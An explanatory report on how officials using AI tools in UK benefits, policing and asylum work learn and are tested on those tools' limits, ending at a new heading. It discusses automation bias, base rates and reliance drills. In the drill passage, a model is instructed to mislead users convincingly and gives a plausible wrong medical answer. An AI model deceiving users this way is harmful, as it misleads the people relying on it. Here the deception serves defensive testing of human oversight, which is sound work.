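# Operator Training and Awareness of AI Limitations in Public-Sector Deployments

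## AI decision tools in government and the people who use them

An AI decision tool is software that uses machine learning or a language model to produce a score, match, summary or recommendation to help an official make a decision. Governments use them to select benefit claims for checking, look for wanted people in crowds and condense asylum interviews. The official still makes the decision, and the public body relies on that official to notice when the tool is wrong. Whether this works depends partly on what the official knows about the tool's limitations, meaning the conditions under which its output is wrong, unreliable or outside its intended use. Training can teach these limitations, but the official also needs the time, evidence and authority to act on that knowledge, and training does little to provide them.

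A benefits officer might open a claim and find a fraud flag on it. A model has compared the claim with past ones and computed a high probability of fraud. The officer can pay the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence, but she cannot see why the model flagged it.

The officer is invented, but the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a similar arrangement. It runs a model on requests for advances, which tide new claimants over until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to the public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. One important difference is that the real employee sees no score and is not told that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group,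 so a referral alone is weaker evidence against the claimant. The record lists "N/A" under "required training".

British benefits work still uses few such models. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one machine learning model in service at DWP and four in development or testing. The department stated in a written answer of October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it uses no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That statement is consistent with the advances model if a check before payment does not count as an investigation.

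### Types of tool and their typical limitations

The fraud flag is based on a risk score. The model gives each claim a number, and claims above a threshold go to staff, as the barristers' magazine Counsel describes for the advances model. An officer who sees only the flag cannot tell a claim just over the threshold from one far above it. More fundamentally, the score rests on correlations across a population and does not refer to the circumstances of the person in front of the officer, as Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *Task 5* of its guidance on AI.

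Those correlations also hold better for some groups than for others. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were correct only 0.58 times as often. A flag counted as correct if a DWP employee then refused the advance, so the model will look more accurate than it is if staff wrongly refuse honest claimants.

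In retrospective facial recognition, police submit an image, such as one from a doorbell camera, and the system returns the most similar custody photographs. The government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that a trained operator looks for a match among them and passes a likely one to an investigating officer for more checks. A similar face may belong to a different person, and the software can return lookalikes even when the person in the image is not in the database. How often this happens depends on the setting and the face. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind the Police National Database at a lower setting and found false positive rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Rejecting false matches is awkward for operators because the software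 selects faces for their similarity to the submitted image.

An **alert** interrupts someone who is doing something else. In live facial recognition, a camera compares passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer who receives an alert compares the two images. The typical limitation is that the system misses someone on the watchlist, so the officer gets no alert and has no prompt to look. The laboratory found that, at the settings two large forces use, the live algorithm had an 89% chance of identifying a person on the watchlist, so it would miss roughly one in nine. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but officers would also stop more people who are not on the watchlist.

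Errors in a language-model summary are less visible, because a summary that is missing an important fact reads as smoothly as a complete one. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Specialists found 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and withdrew them before any caseworker saw them. The pilot found that the tool left decision quality unchanged, but that finding applies only to vetted summaries. The pilot did not test whether caseworkers would have caught the bad ones. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which makes checking slow, and 23% of users were not fully confident in them.

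The tool went into operation in April 2026. Decision-makers must still read all the evidence, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). A caseworker who does so seems unlikely to save the 23 minutes per case that the pilot reported, unless the summary serves mainly as a refresher, which is how some users described it. AI-drafted letters and decisions have the same weakness, and officials may also sign reasons that were not their own.

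### Who decides what

The benefits officer is the **operator**, the person who receives the output and acts on it in a particular case. Her **supervisor** decides how many cases she gets in a day, which of them someone rechecks, and whether an override (a decision that departs from the tool's output) needs a second signature. A **senior decision-maker** approves the tool and sets the terms of its use, including the threshold and which kind of staff will use it. The term also covers an official who makes major decisions based on advice that a tool helped produce. The **deployer** is the organisation that uses the tool under its own authority, and the provider is the one that develops or supplies it. DWP's record lists no third party, so the department is both. Police forces, by contrast, mostly buy their face-matching software from companies.

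Operators have to work with choices made by more senior officials. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An operator reviewing the resulting lists could be excellent at comparing faces and still have no say over how many wrong matches she receives. The officials who made that choice needed to know how many people would be wrongly listed for each extra suspect.

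### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its reliability warrants, at the expense of other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, uses a distinction from human factors research between two kinds of error that this bias causes. A claims officer makes a commission error when she refuses an honest claimant because of a wrong flag. She makes an omission error when she pays a fraudulent claim because it carries no flag, although the papers in front of her would have revealed the fraud.

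Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the table, a missing flag counts as advice to pay.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Appropriate reliance: she refuses a fraudulent claim or pays an honest one | Under-reliance: she pays a flagged fraud or refuses an honest claim with no flag. Algorithm aversion leads here |
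| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance: a commission error if she acts on a false flag, an omission error if she pays an unflagged fraud | Appropriate reliance: she overrides the false flag or finds the fraud for herself |

The cells record outcomes but not reasoning, so an officer who always agrees with the tool without reading anything will stay in the top left cell as long as the tool is right. Her reliance is visible only when the tool errs, which may be rare with a good tool. Worse, good tools seem to encourage this reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

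The ICO points out that staff may fear being held liable for disagreeing with a system. An officer with that fear could follow the tool despite knowing its error rates well.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose the officer's department receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
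| **Fraudulent** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Honest** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%. The general rule, with the base rate standing for the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is:

share of flags that are right = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false flag rate]

Here that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154.

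Suppose the officer knows only that the tool "catches 90% of fraud". She will be tempted to conclude that a flagged claim is 90% likely to be fraudulent. But 90% is the share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags, not the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. It doesn't account for honest claims, which make up most of those flagged. If she refuses every flagged claim, the department stops 90 frauds but also denies money to 495 honest people.

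After some months of seeing that about five in six flagged claims are not fraudulent, an operator can make the opposite mistake and start approving them without checking. But a flagged claim is still about 145 times as likely to be fraudulent as an unflagged one (15.4% against 0.11%). A flag therefore justifies checking the papers, though it is a very poor reason on its own to refuse the claim.

The 15% applies to this pool of claims, not to the tool in general. The National Audit Office reported in 2025 that 20% of the claims DWP examined in its Targeted Case Review, a programme for claims at risk of being wrong, were incorrect. At that base rate, with the same detection and false flag rates, the 10,000 claims would yield 1,800 true flags and 400 false ones, so 82% of flags would be right. An officer who moved between the two pools would need to change how she handled the tool's flags, even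 though the software was the same.

Even when a tool looks for something rare, most of its alerts can be correct if its false positive rate is low enough. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Wanted people are rare in a crowd, but the false positive rate was 0.0003%, thousands of times lower than the 5% in the example.

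Officers need to know what share of a tool's alerts are correct, but official figures often leave this out, and training cannot supply it if the department does not have it. The police study *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports how often the system identifies people who are on the watchlist and how often it wrongly identifies people who are not, but not the share of alerts that are correct. DWP reports that its advances model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than a random sample, but working out the share of correct flags from this also requires the base rate of fraud, which the department does not know precisely. Schofield (2025), the department's permanent secretary, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that it runs no formal random enquiry programme to measure the proportion of fraudulent requests. It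 estimates fraud and error on advances at between nothing and £60 million, out of £0.8 billion paid in 2024–25. Very roughly, treating value as a stand-in for number, the share of its flags that are correct could be anywhere from near zero to a little over a fifth.

### Cause or accompaniment

Poor training does not always explain poor decisions in a public body, as a recent case shows. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, matched Home Office travel records against Child Benefit claims to find claimants who had left the country. The system used data matching, not machine learning, but staff had to act on a flag much as the benefits officer does. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that HMRC knew the records could mislead because they show an intention to travel, not a departure. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked for signs of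 continuing employment in the UK, which removed 12% of matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

HMRC used temporary staff for the rollout in August 2025. It judged the employment check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reported that more than 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. The audit office estimates that 38% of the matches investigated were ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot.

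Results worsened when HMRC brought in inexperienced staff. But HMRC had also widened the search from the last 12 months of travel to five years, and it later let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, which it gives as the reason for the lower percentage. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme. Managers had taken the employment check away from the temporary staff, so those staff could not have misjudged it. Training them to do the check might have spared many of the claimants, as might keeping it with experienced staff and opening fewer enquiries.

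The effect of training is hard to isolate because an organisation that rushes a tool into service may skimp on training, staffing and supervision all at once, and any of these could cause bad decisions. All users of the Police National Database receive training, according to the official account of the laboratory's test, *Summary* (2025), while DWP's record for the advances model lists none, but neither fact shows which group makes better decisions. DWP has tried to change its employees' decisions by hiding the model from them instead of teaching them about it. Its record gives the reason as mitigating human bias, but includes no comparison with employees who can see the score.

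Research therefore needs to establish whether a lack of training or awareness causes officials to make bad decisions with these tools or is only correlated with such decisions. This requires comparing officials who differ in little besides what they know about a tool, on cases where someone has established the right decision independently of both the official and the tool.

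## What operators and senior officials need to know and do

A benefits officer who receives a wrong flag has to get through five steps to catch the error:

1. She knows that the tool makes this kind of error.
2. She notices signs of it in the claim she is reading.
3. She checks the flag against evidence that does not come from the tool.
4. She weighs the flag against that evidence and decides correctly.
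5. She has the time to do all this and the authority to override.

Training can do a lot for the first step and almost nothing for the last.

### What training can and cannot supply

Before a department can train staff on a model's errors, it has to discover them and be willing to disclose them. An instructor can then explain in an hour that a fraud model flags older claimants too often, or that face-matching software returns lookalikes. The DWP employees who check requests for advances cannot begin to learn about their model's errors, because the department hides the model from them.

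Noticing an error is harder, since the officer must remember the relevant fact while handling the claim it applies to, perhaps months after the course. Practice on realistic cases should help. Some errors leave no sign, such as an omission from an asylum summary. A designer could link each sentence of the summary to the transcript to expose invented sentences, but the caseworker would still have to read the transcript to find omissions.

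To check a tool's output, staff need evidence that the tool did not have. *Human vs Machine*, an essay from the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes a fictional social worker who takes a call about a child who has missed a week of school. Her tool rates the child as low risk, but she phones the mother, finds her wildly erratic and escalates the case. Training can teach staff which sources are independent of the tool, as HMRC's employment check was, but only their employer can give them access.

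To decide well, the officer must give the flag the right weight, so she needs the department's figures on how often its flags are right. She must also ignore irrelevant considerations. In another of the essay's examples, the social worker overrides a low-risk rating mainly because a colleague told her that morning about a different child who died. A log of overrides would show the same entry for both cases.

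The fifth step is management's responsibility. London social workers who take first calls about children told Nesta that they handle 10 to 15 cases a day, which at the upper end leaves about half an hour for each. Training cannot give them more time. Managers also decide what happens to an officer whose override turns out to be wrong.

A weakness at any step limits the whole sequence. Suppose an officer completes four of the five steps 90% of the time when she reaches them, but notices the signs only 75% of the time. She will catch 0.9⁴ × 0.75, or about 49%, of the tool's errors. If a course taught her every limitation perfectly, her success at the first step would rise to 100%, but she would still catch only about 55% of the errors.

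Managers can bypass the first two steps by making a check compulsory. HMRC did this with the employment check in its pilot, so nobody had to suspect that a particular match was wrong before checking it. The drawback is that staff also spend time checking cases where the tool was right.

### Competences for each role

The table lists what each role needs to be able to do, based on the five steps. Trials of training can test whether people with these competences make better decisions.

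| Step | Operator | Supervisor | Senior decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Know the error** | Names the tool's main errors and the cases where they are likely | Collects the errors that staff find and reports them to the people who maintain the tool | Knows the error rates on the department's own cases, including for different groups, and knows what nobody has measured |
| **Notice it** | Picks out those errors in realistic cases | Rechecks a sample of cases where staff agreed with the tool, as well as overrides | Insists on a display that shows staff what they need to see |
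| **Check** | Finds and reads evidence that does not come from the tool | Makes sure that staff can reach this evidence and do use it | Withholds approval if staff would have nothing to check the output against |
| **Decide** | Gives the output a weight that fits its record, and explains the decision | Tells good overrides from bad ones and gives feedback on both | Sets the threshold knowing how many people each kind of error will harm |
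| **Have time and authority** | Overrides when the evidence supports it, and asks for help when it is unclear | Sets caseloads that leave time to check, and protects staff who override for good reasons | Pays for that time, and withdraws the tool if staff cannot catch enough of its errors |

A supervisor who rechecks only the cases in which officers overrode the tool will find mistaken overrides but miss the cases in which officers were wrong to follow it. Her staff will soon learn that they won't be faulted for agreeing with the tool.

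Most of what senior decision-makers need to know and do requires little knowledge of how machine learning works. They mainly need to know about their own department's cases, its staff and the evidence available to them. A general briefing on AI will not cover these.

### Comparison with the regulator's training content

The ICO recommends that operator training cover the basics of machine learning, the limitations of AI and automated decision support, the benefits and risks of using such systems to assist judgement, and how to manage cognitive biases. It wants trainers to stress uncertainty, to explain indicators such as confidence intervals, and to show that different measures of error can conflict. Trainers should also avoid portraying AI systems as human-like.

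The ICO's checklist covers the operator's first and fourth steps fairly well. Under the checklist, staff should understand the system's strengths and limitations and apply its results to the individual case instead of uniformly. It also treats distrust of automation, like over-reliance, as a bias to manage.

The guidance gives less attention to the second and third steps. It recommends examples of common misjudgements, but not practice at finding a particular tool's errors among its correct outputs. It tells staff to combine the model's results with what they know of the person affected, which assumes that they have information the model lacks. On the fifth step, it asks organisations for strong accountability, which could make officers more careful or, if they fear blame for disagreeing with the tool, more likely to follow it. It does not discuss caseloads, and the curriculum is for operators,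 with no equivalent for supervisors or senior officials.

The checklist includes understanding the correlations that link the input data to the model's prediction, but this looks doubtful as a way of catching errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. In another study he cites, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. The ICO's separate reason for the item is that an official should be able to explain a decision to the person it affects.

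### Why more suspicion can mean more errors

An officer who looks for errors will sometimes see them in correct outputs. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *o* the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overrides. Then:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

The first term counts the tool's errors that she does not correct, and the second counts the errors she adds. The table applies the formula to a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases, with no operator, with a reasonably good operator, and with the same operator after a course that has only made her more suspicious.

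| | Tool's errors remaining | Errors added | Final error rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool alone** | 10.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| **d = 50%, o = 2%** | 5.0% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| **d = 60%, o = 8%** | 4.0% | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.2% |

After the course the officer catches more of the tool's errors, but her decisions are now worse than the tool's own. (In the middle row the last two figures match only because *d* is 50%.) Her override rate has almost doubled, which a manager might take for healthy scepticism. Green notes that some official guidance, including the ICO's, treats agreeing with an algorithm very often as a sign that the decision is really automated. A department that responded to such guidance by urging staff to override more often could move from the second row to the third.

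An operator improves on the tool only if *d/o* is greater than *(1 − e)/e*, where *e* is the tool's error rate and *d* and *o* are the shares of wrong and right outputs that she overrides. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. This is one reason to take seriously a recommendation in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the public sector by Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), that managers should effectively bar staff from interfering with a system's outputs where it performs substantially better than people at part of a task. The guide also warns that officials who follow a tool unthinkingly may be unlawfully giving up their discretion, so the recommendation could only apply to parts of a decision that the law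 does not reserve for an official's judgement.

A tool's error rate also differs between types of output. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, 495 of the 585 flags were wrong. If a flag counts as advice to refuse, *e* is 85% for flagged claims, and an officer who overrode flags at random would reduce the number of errors. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged claims were fraudulent, so she would need to be about 940 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one before her overrides reduced errors there. Advising officers to be more suspicious of the tool's outputs therefore makes sense for flagged claims but not for unflagged ones.

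All of this counts every error equally, but a department may not want to. Refusing an honest claimant her rent money is arguably worse than paying one fraudulent advance. Senior officials can give each kind of error a different weight, but they have to choose the weights themselves, because operator training can't settle how serious each error is.

Some people do much better than the officer in the example. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts annotated text with the help of suggested labels. They accepted fully correct suggestions over 99% of the time, and the median user left a wrong label unchanged 17% of the time. If all their changes to wrong labels were correct, *d* was about 83% and *o* under 1%. With a 10% error rate, that would leave at most about 2.6% of cases wrong. But one user accepted 58% of the wrong labels despite above-average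 accuracy in the study's first stage, so people who are good at a task can evidently still be bad at catching a machine's errors in it.

### Skill, attention and effort

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) explained why overseeing a machine can be harder than doing its work. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including the abnormal cases. Those cases demand more skill than usual, but the operator's skill has faded because the machine now does the routine work. She also noted that the first people to monitor an automated system often draw on skills they built by doing the job manually, which later recruits will lack. The asylum caseworkers who learned to analyse transcripts before the summary tool arrived may have the same advantage over their successors.

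People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and this kind of knowledge develops through use and feedback. Bainbridge expected people taught it in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it. Forcing people to pay attention does not work well either. She observed that operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A caseworker who must tick a box to confirm that she has read the evidence can presumably do so just as inattentively.

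Bainbridge thought the deepest problem was that the organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the machine is doing the job well. She called this an impossible task. She also thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at intervening. The arithmetic of overrides supports this, since the operator has to be more discriminating when *e* is lower. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea to the standard remedies of human factors engineering, including training, because a remedy can worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The course that only made staff suspicious would be an example.

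A caseworker can stop and reread the file if her caseload allows it, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds to understand a fault.

Limited attention explains much of why operators miss a tool's errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), brought together two problems usually studied separately: automation bias, and complacency, in which people monitor automation too little. Complacency occurs when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An officer with a ringing telephone and a queue of claims will look away from the work that a tool seems to be handling. This is a reasonable way to divide her attention as long as the tool is right. The competition for attention also suggests why a warning may achieve little, since it gives her another thing to remember without reducing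 her other work.

Even when people have only one task, they are less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), found this in an experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions but presented them as coming from an AI. They scored the last seven tables, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

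The experiment also tested the effect of a small burden. Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, but they also made fewer wrong overrides. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but no different once the researchers adjusted for other factors. So the burden reduced both *d* and *o*, a trade-off that the safety report's summary does not mention. A department that demands written reasons for each override might see the same effect, and whether its decisions improved would depend on how often its tool was wrong.

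Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also made more wrong overrides. This is not a good reason for departments to recruit sceptics or try to create them, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured suspicion. With a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, each percentage point of wrong overrides would count twelve times as heavily against each point of errors caught as it did in the study, and the sceptics' advantage might disappear.

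The detection rates for different kinds of error are more informative about training. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of planted errors that were simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those that used figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions. The definitions were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, so displaying them was clearly not enough. In one table, the suggestion was right but hard to verify without specialist knowledge, and just 21% of participants accepted it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already trying.

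The participants were online workers with no stake in the outcome. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it provides little evidence about whether the suggestions made people perform worse than they would have alone.

### Whether people can do what policies ask

Green doubts that changes at the operator level can fix any of this. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He concludes from the evidence that people cannot reliably perform any of these functions. They misjudge the quality of algorithmic advice and usually make worse decisions when they depart from it. Citing earlier reviews, including Parasuraman and Manzey's, he reports that training reduces some aspects of automation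 bias but does not eliminate it.

He then gives three reasons to doubt that better training or design could fully solve the problem. The first, from Bainbridge, is that staff must control the quality of a system that predicts better than they do. The second is that governments want algorithms for their consistency and human oversight for its flexibility, and policies require both without specifying which takes priority. The third would apply even if oversight worked perfectly. Having an overseer makes it easier to adopt a tool that violates people's rights, and when something goes wrong, leaders and suppliers can blame the overseer.

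Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting a tool for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will use the tool. The public or an elected body would review the case, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the tool after adoption. Much of the senior decision-maker's column in the table above is about carrying out these steps properly.

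Expertise may not protect operators from automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues write that it affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. They base this on decades of research on automation in general. When they reviewed 35 systematic reviews of AI in government, they were surprised by how little of that literature dealt with automation bias. They also found that some bureaucrats used an algorithm despite having misgivings about it, so training that aims only to change attitudes may not be enough.

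Some research may exaggerate automation bias because of who took part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Studies that gave domain experts a task from their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none were of this type. Thirteen studies that differ in many other ways cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that the bias is not equally strong everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that it appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

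Whether oversight is possible also depends on what the operator can see. Bainbridge's argument applies fully to a facial recognition operator who compares the same two images as the software, because she has no independent evidence. The social worker who telephoned the mother needed only one fact that her tool lacked, and the time to find it, even if the tool made better predictions in general.

Training also does not have to eliminate automation bias to be worthwhile. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, an operator who corrects half of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs reduces the error rate to 6.8%, even though she is still biased. Green's argument is much stronger against using such an operator to justify a bad tool. If the tool were wrong in 40% of cases, the same operator would leave more than 21% of cases wrong, and the department should not be using it.

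In task-specific training, staff would practise on a mix of the tool's past errors and correct outputs, and get feedback on both. Departments can also change the work itself. Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, although Zerilli and colleagues warn that staff may dislike systems that force them to pay attention. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether outputs are right and another correct the wrong ones, so that nobody saves effort by agreeing with the tool. To find out whether any of these measures has raised *d* without raising *o* too far, a department needs to watch its staff handle cases where it already knows whether the tool is right.

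## How awareness of a tool's limits is tested

A department can assess whether its staff understand a tool's limitations by checking training records, questioning staff, or watching them work on cases where the tool is wrong. Records and questionnaires require few resources, but what they measure may have little to do with the decisions staff make. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Only tests in which staff make decisions come close to measuring this impact.

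### Records, ratings and quizzes

Course completion is the weakest evidence that an operator understands a tool's limits. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) considers how auditors might check the EU's requirement that people who oversee high-risk AI systems understand their limitations. A checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, is efficient but risks assuming that oversight works without testing it. A completion record shows that an officer attended, but not what she remembers or whether the provider has since updated the model and changed its errors.

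Self-rated literacy, in which staff score their own understanding of AI, mostly measures confidence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) links overestimating one's own competence to relying too little on AI. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. After each batch of ten reviews, they estimated how many they had answered correctly with the AI's help and how many the AI had got right. On average, they estimated their own score almost correctly (about 6.5, against an actual 6.4) but underestimated the AI's (5.8, against 8), and so wrongly rated themselves above it. The least accurate quarter of participants misjudged the AI most, so self-ratings may be least informative about the people who most need training.

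A knowledge quiz has the advantage of having right answers. A good one would ask about the department's own tool, for example how many of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent. An officer who answers 90 when the figure is 15 has confused the detection rate with the share of flags that are right, and a trainer can correct that in minutes. But a quiz prompts her to recall the fact, and reviewing a claim usually doesn't. The participants in He and colleagues' study had all passed two questions on the instructions, which covered the task but not the AI's limits, and they still did worse than the AI whose advice they were free to follow. Similarly, participants in Beck and colleagues' study often failed to apply definitions that were on their screens.

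### Predicting where the tool will fail

In a harder test, the officer sees a set of claims without the tool's output and predicts which ones the tool will get wrong. This requires her to apply what she knows to particular cases. If the tool is right on 90% of the claims, an officer who predicts "right" every time will score 90% even if she knows nothing about the tool. The trainer should instead count separately how many of the tool's failures she predicted and how many of its successes she wrongly expected to be failures. Her estimate of the tool's overall accuracy is even less useful, since she may not know which claims it gets wrong.

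In one study, He and colleagues tried to improve people's estimates of an AI's accuracy through practice. Some participants worked through eight reviews, half of which the AI got wrong. They judged whether its advice was correct, adjusted the highlighted words meant to explain it, and got feedback after each review. Their estimates did not improve.

Operators who can predict a tool's errors may still make bad decisions. For example, an officer may know that the tool wrongly flags many older claimants and still refuse the next one it flags because she has a queue.

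### Seeded errors in simulation

In a simulation, the officer decides practice cases in which the trainer has planted some wrong outputs from the tool. Researchers have used planted errors in trials with physicians and in an aircraft-identification task. The method tests whether she notices, checks and overrides an error, which is most of what the department needs from her.

Langer and colleagues point out that such tests take expertise and money, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after the software or staff change. They suggest combining the approaches by using an empirical test where a checklist does not give a clear enough result.

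A simulation can overstate how well an officer catches a tool's errors. She knows she is being tested, no phone calls interrupt her, and errors are probably much more common than at work. How often targets appear matters a lot in baggage screening. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes the target prevalence effect, in which people are less likely to detect a target the rarer it is. If the same holds for a tool's errors, an officer who catches 80% of them when half the outputs are wrong will catch a smaller share when one in a hundred is wrong.

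The choice of errors also affects the score. People catch simple slips far more easily than misapplied definitions, so a test with only swapped digits would give misleadingly high scores. It's better to use the tool's real past errors. These should include some that staff didn't catch, such as errors found through appeals or random checks, because a test made up only of errors staff caught would also be too easy.

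### Reliance drills

Seeding errors in live work removes much of the artificiality. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a way of doing it, which they compare to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. They define a user as over-reliant when she attempts to follow AI advice on a problem that she would solve more effectively on her own. A reliance drill deliberately makes a real AI system less effective to test whether she does this. It has five steps:

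1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake must not be too obvious, but it must make the advice worse than the user's own work. Where any error is unacceptable, a small one is enough. Where speed matters too, managers have to judge how inaccurate a quick answer can be before a slower human one is better. If they cannot say, they can plant mistakes of varying severity.
2. **Assess the risk.** Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic and also the most dangerous. The risk is higher when decisions are urgent or irreversible.
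3. **Run the drill.** The user receives the altered output and either rejects it or tries to act on it.
4. **Look for harm.** Investigators make sure that the bad advice went no further, correct any damage and debrief the user.
5. **Correct over-reliance.** The first response is a warning, then a course. If many users fail, the organisation changes its procedures or, at the extreme, withdraws the AI.

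Investigators can introduce errors into a tool's output by editing it or by instructing a language model to make a mistake. The paper demonstrates the second method with GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, and an exam question about a breathless patient with an abnormal heart sound. The model typically gives the correct answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. When told to mislead the user convincingly, it answered that the cause was a narrowed valve and gave a plausible reason. Instructing a model takes less work than editing by hand, but it gives investigators less control over the error. If the tool being tested flags fraud, they could simply reverse the flag.

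Hunter and colleagues call a user who accepts the bad output "potentially" over-reliant. Their definition compares what she did with what she would have done alone, which the drill does not observe, so the drill cannot confirm over-reliance. An officer who accepts a false flag may trust the tool too much, or she may be unable to judge that kind of claim at all, in which case a course on automation bias won't help her. The drill also cannot detect under-reliance, because an officer who rejects everything the tool produces will pass every time. The paper acknowledges under-reliance as a problem and recommends debriefings that explain what the AI does well, but a department should also score how staff treat correct outputs.

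In the main example, doctors check AI-drafted emails to patients, and about one email in 1,000 contains an error planted as a drill. The email system blocks the doctor from sending anything during the drill, and she can suspend drills if a patient needs an urgent reply. Managers may also time drills to avoid emergencies. In nuclear command and control, the proposal would allow drills only in a separate training environment. It also calls for organisations to watch for damage to morale, since staff may become anxious if they expect to be tricked at any moment.

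A benefits department would need similar protections. The system would have to hold the officer's decision before it reached the claimant, restore the real output and return the claim to its place in the queue. Even a short delay can hurt someone waiting for rent money, so urgent payments should be exempt.

Reliance drills are still only a proposal. The paper outlines a randomised trial with about 150 medical students but reports no results. The drill frequency it suggests also looks too low for judging individuals. A doctor who checks 50 emails a day would see a planted error about once a month, so she would need more than eight years to see 100.

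### Threat images in airport screening

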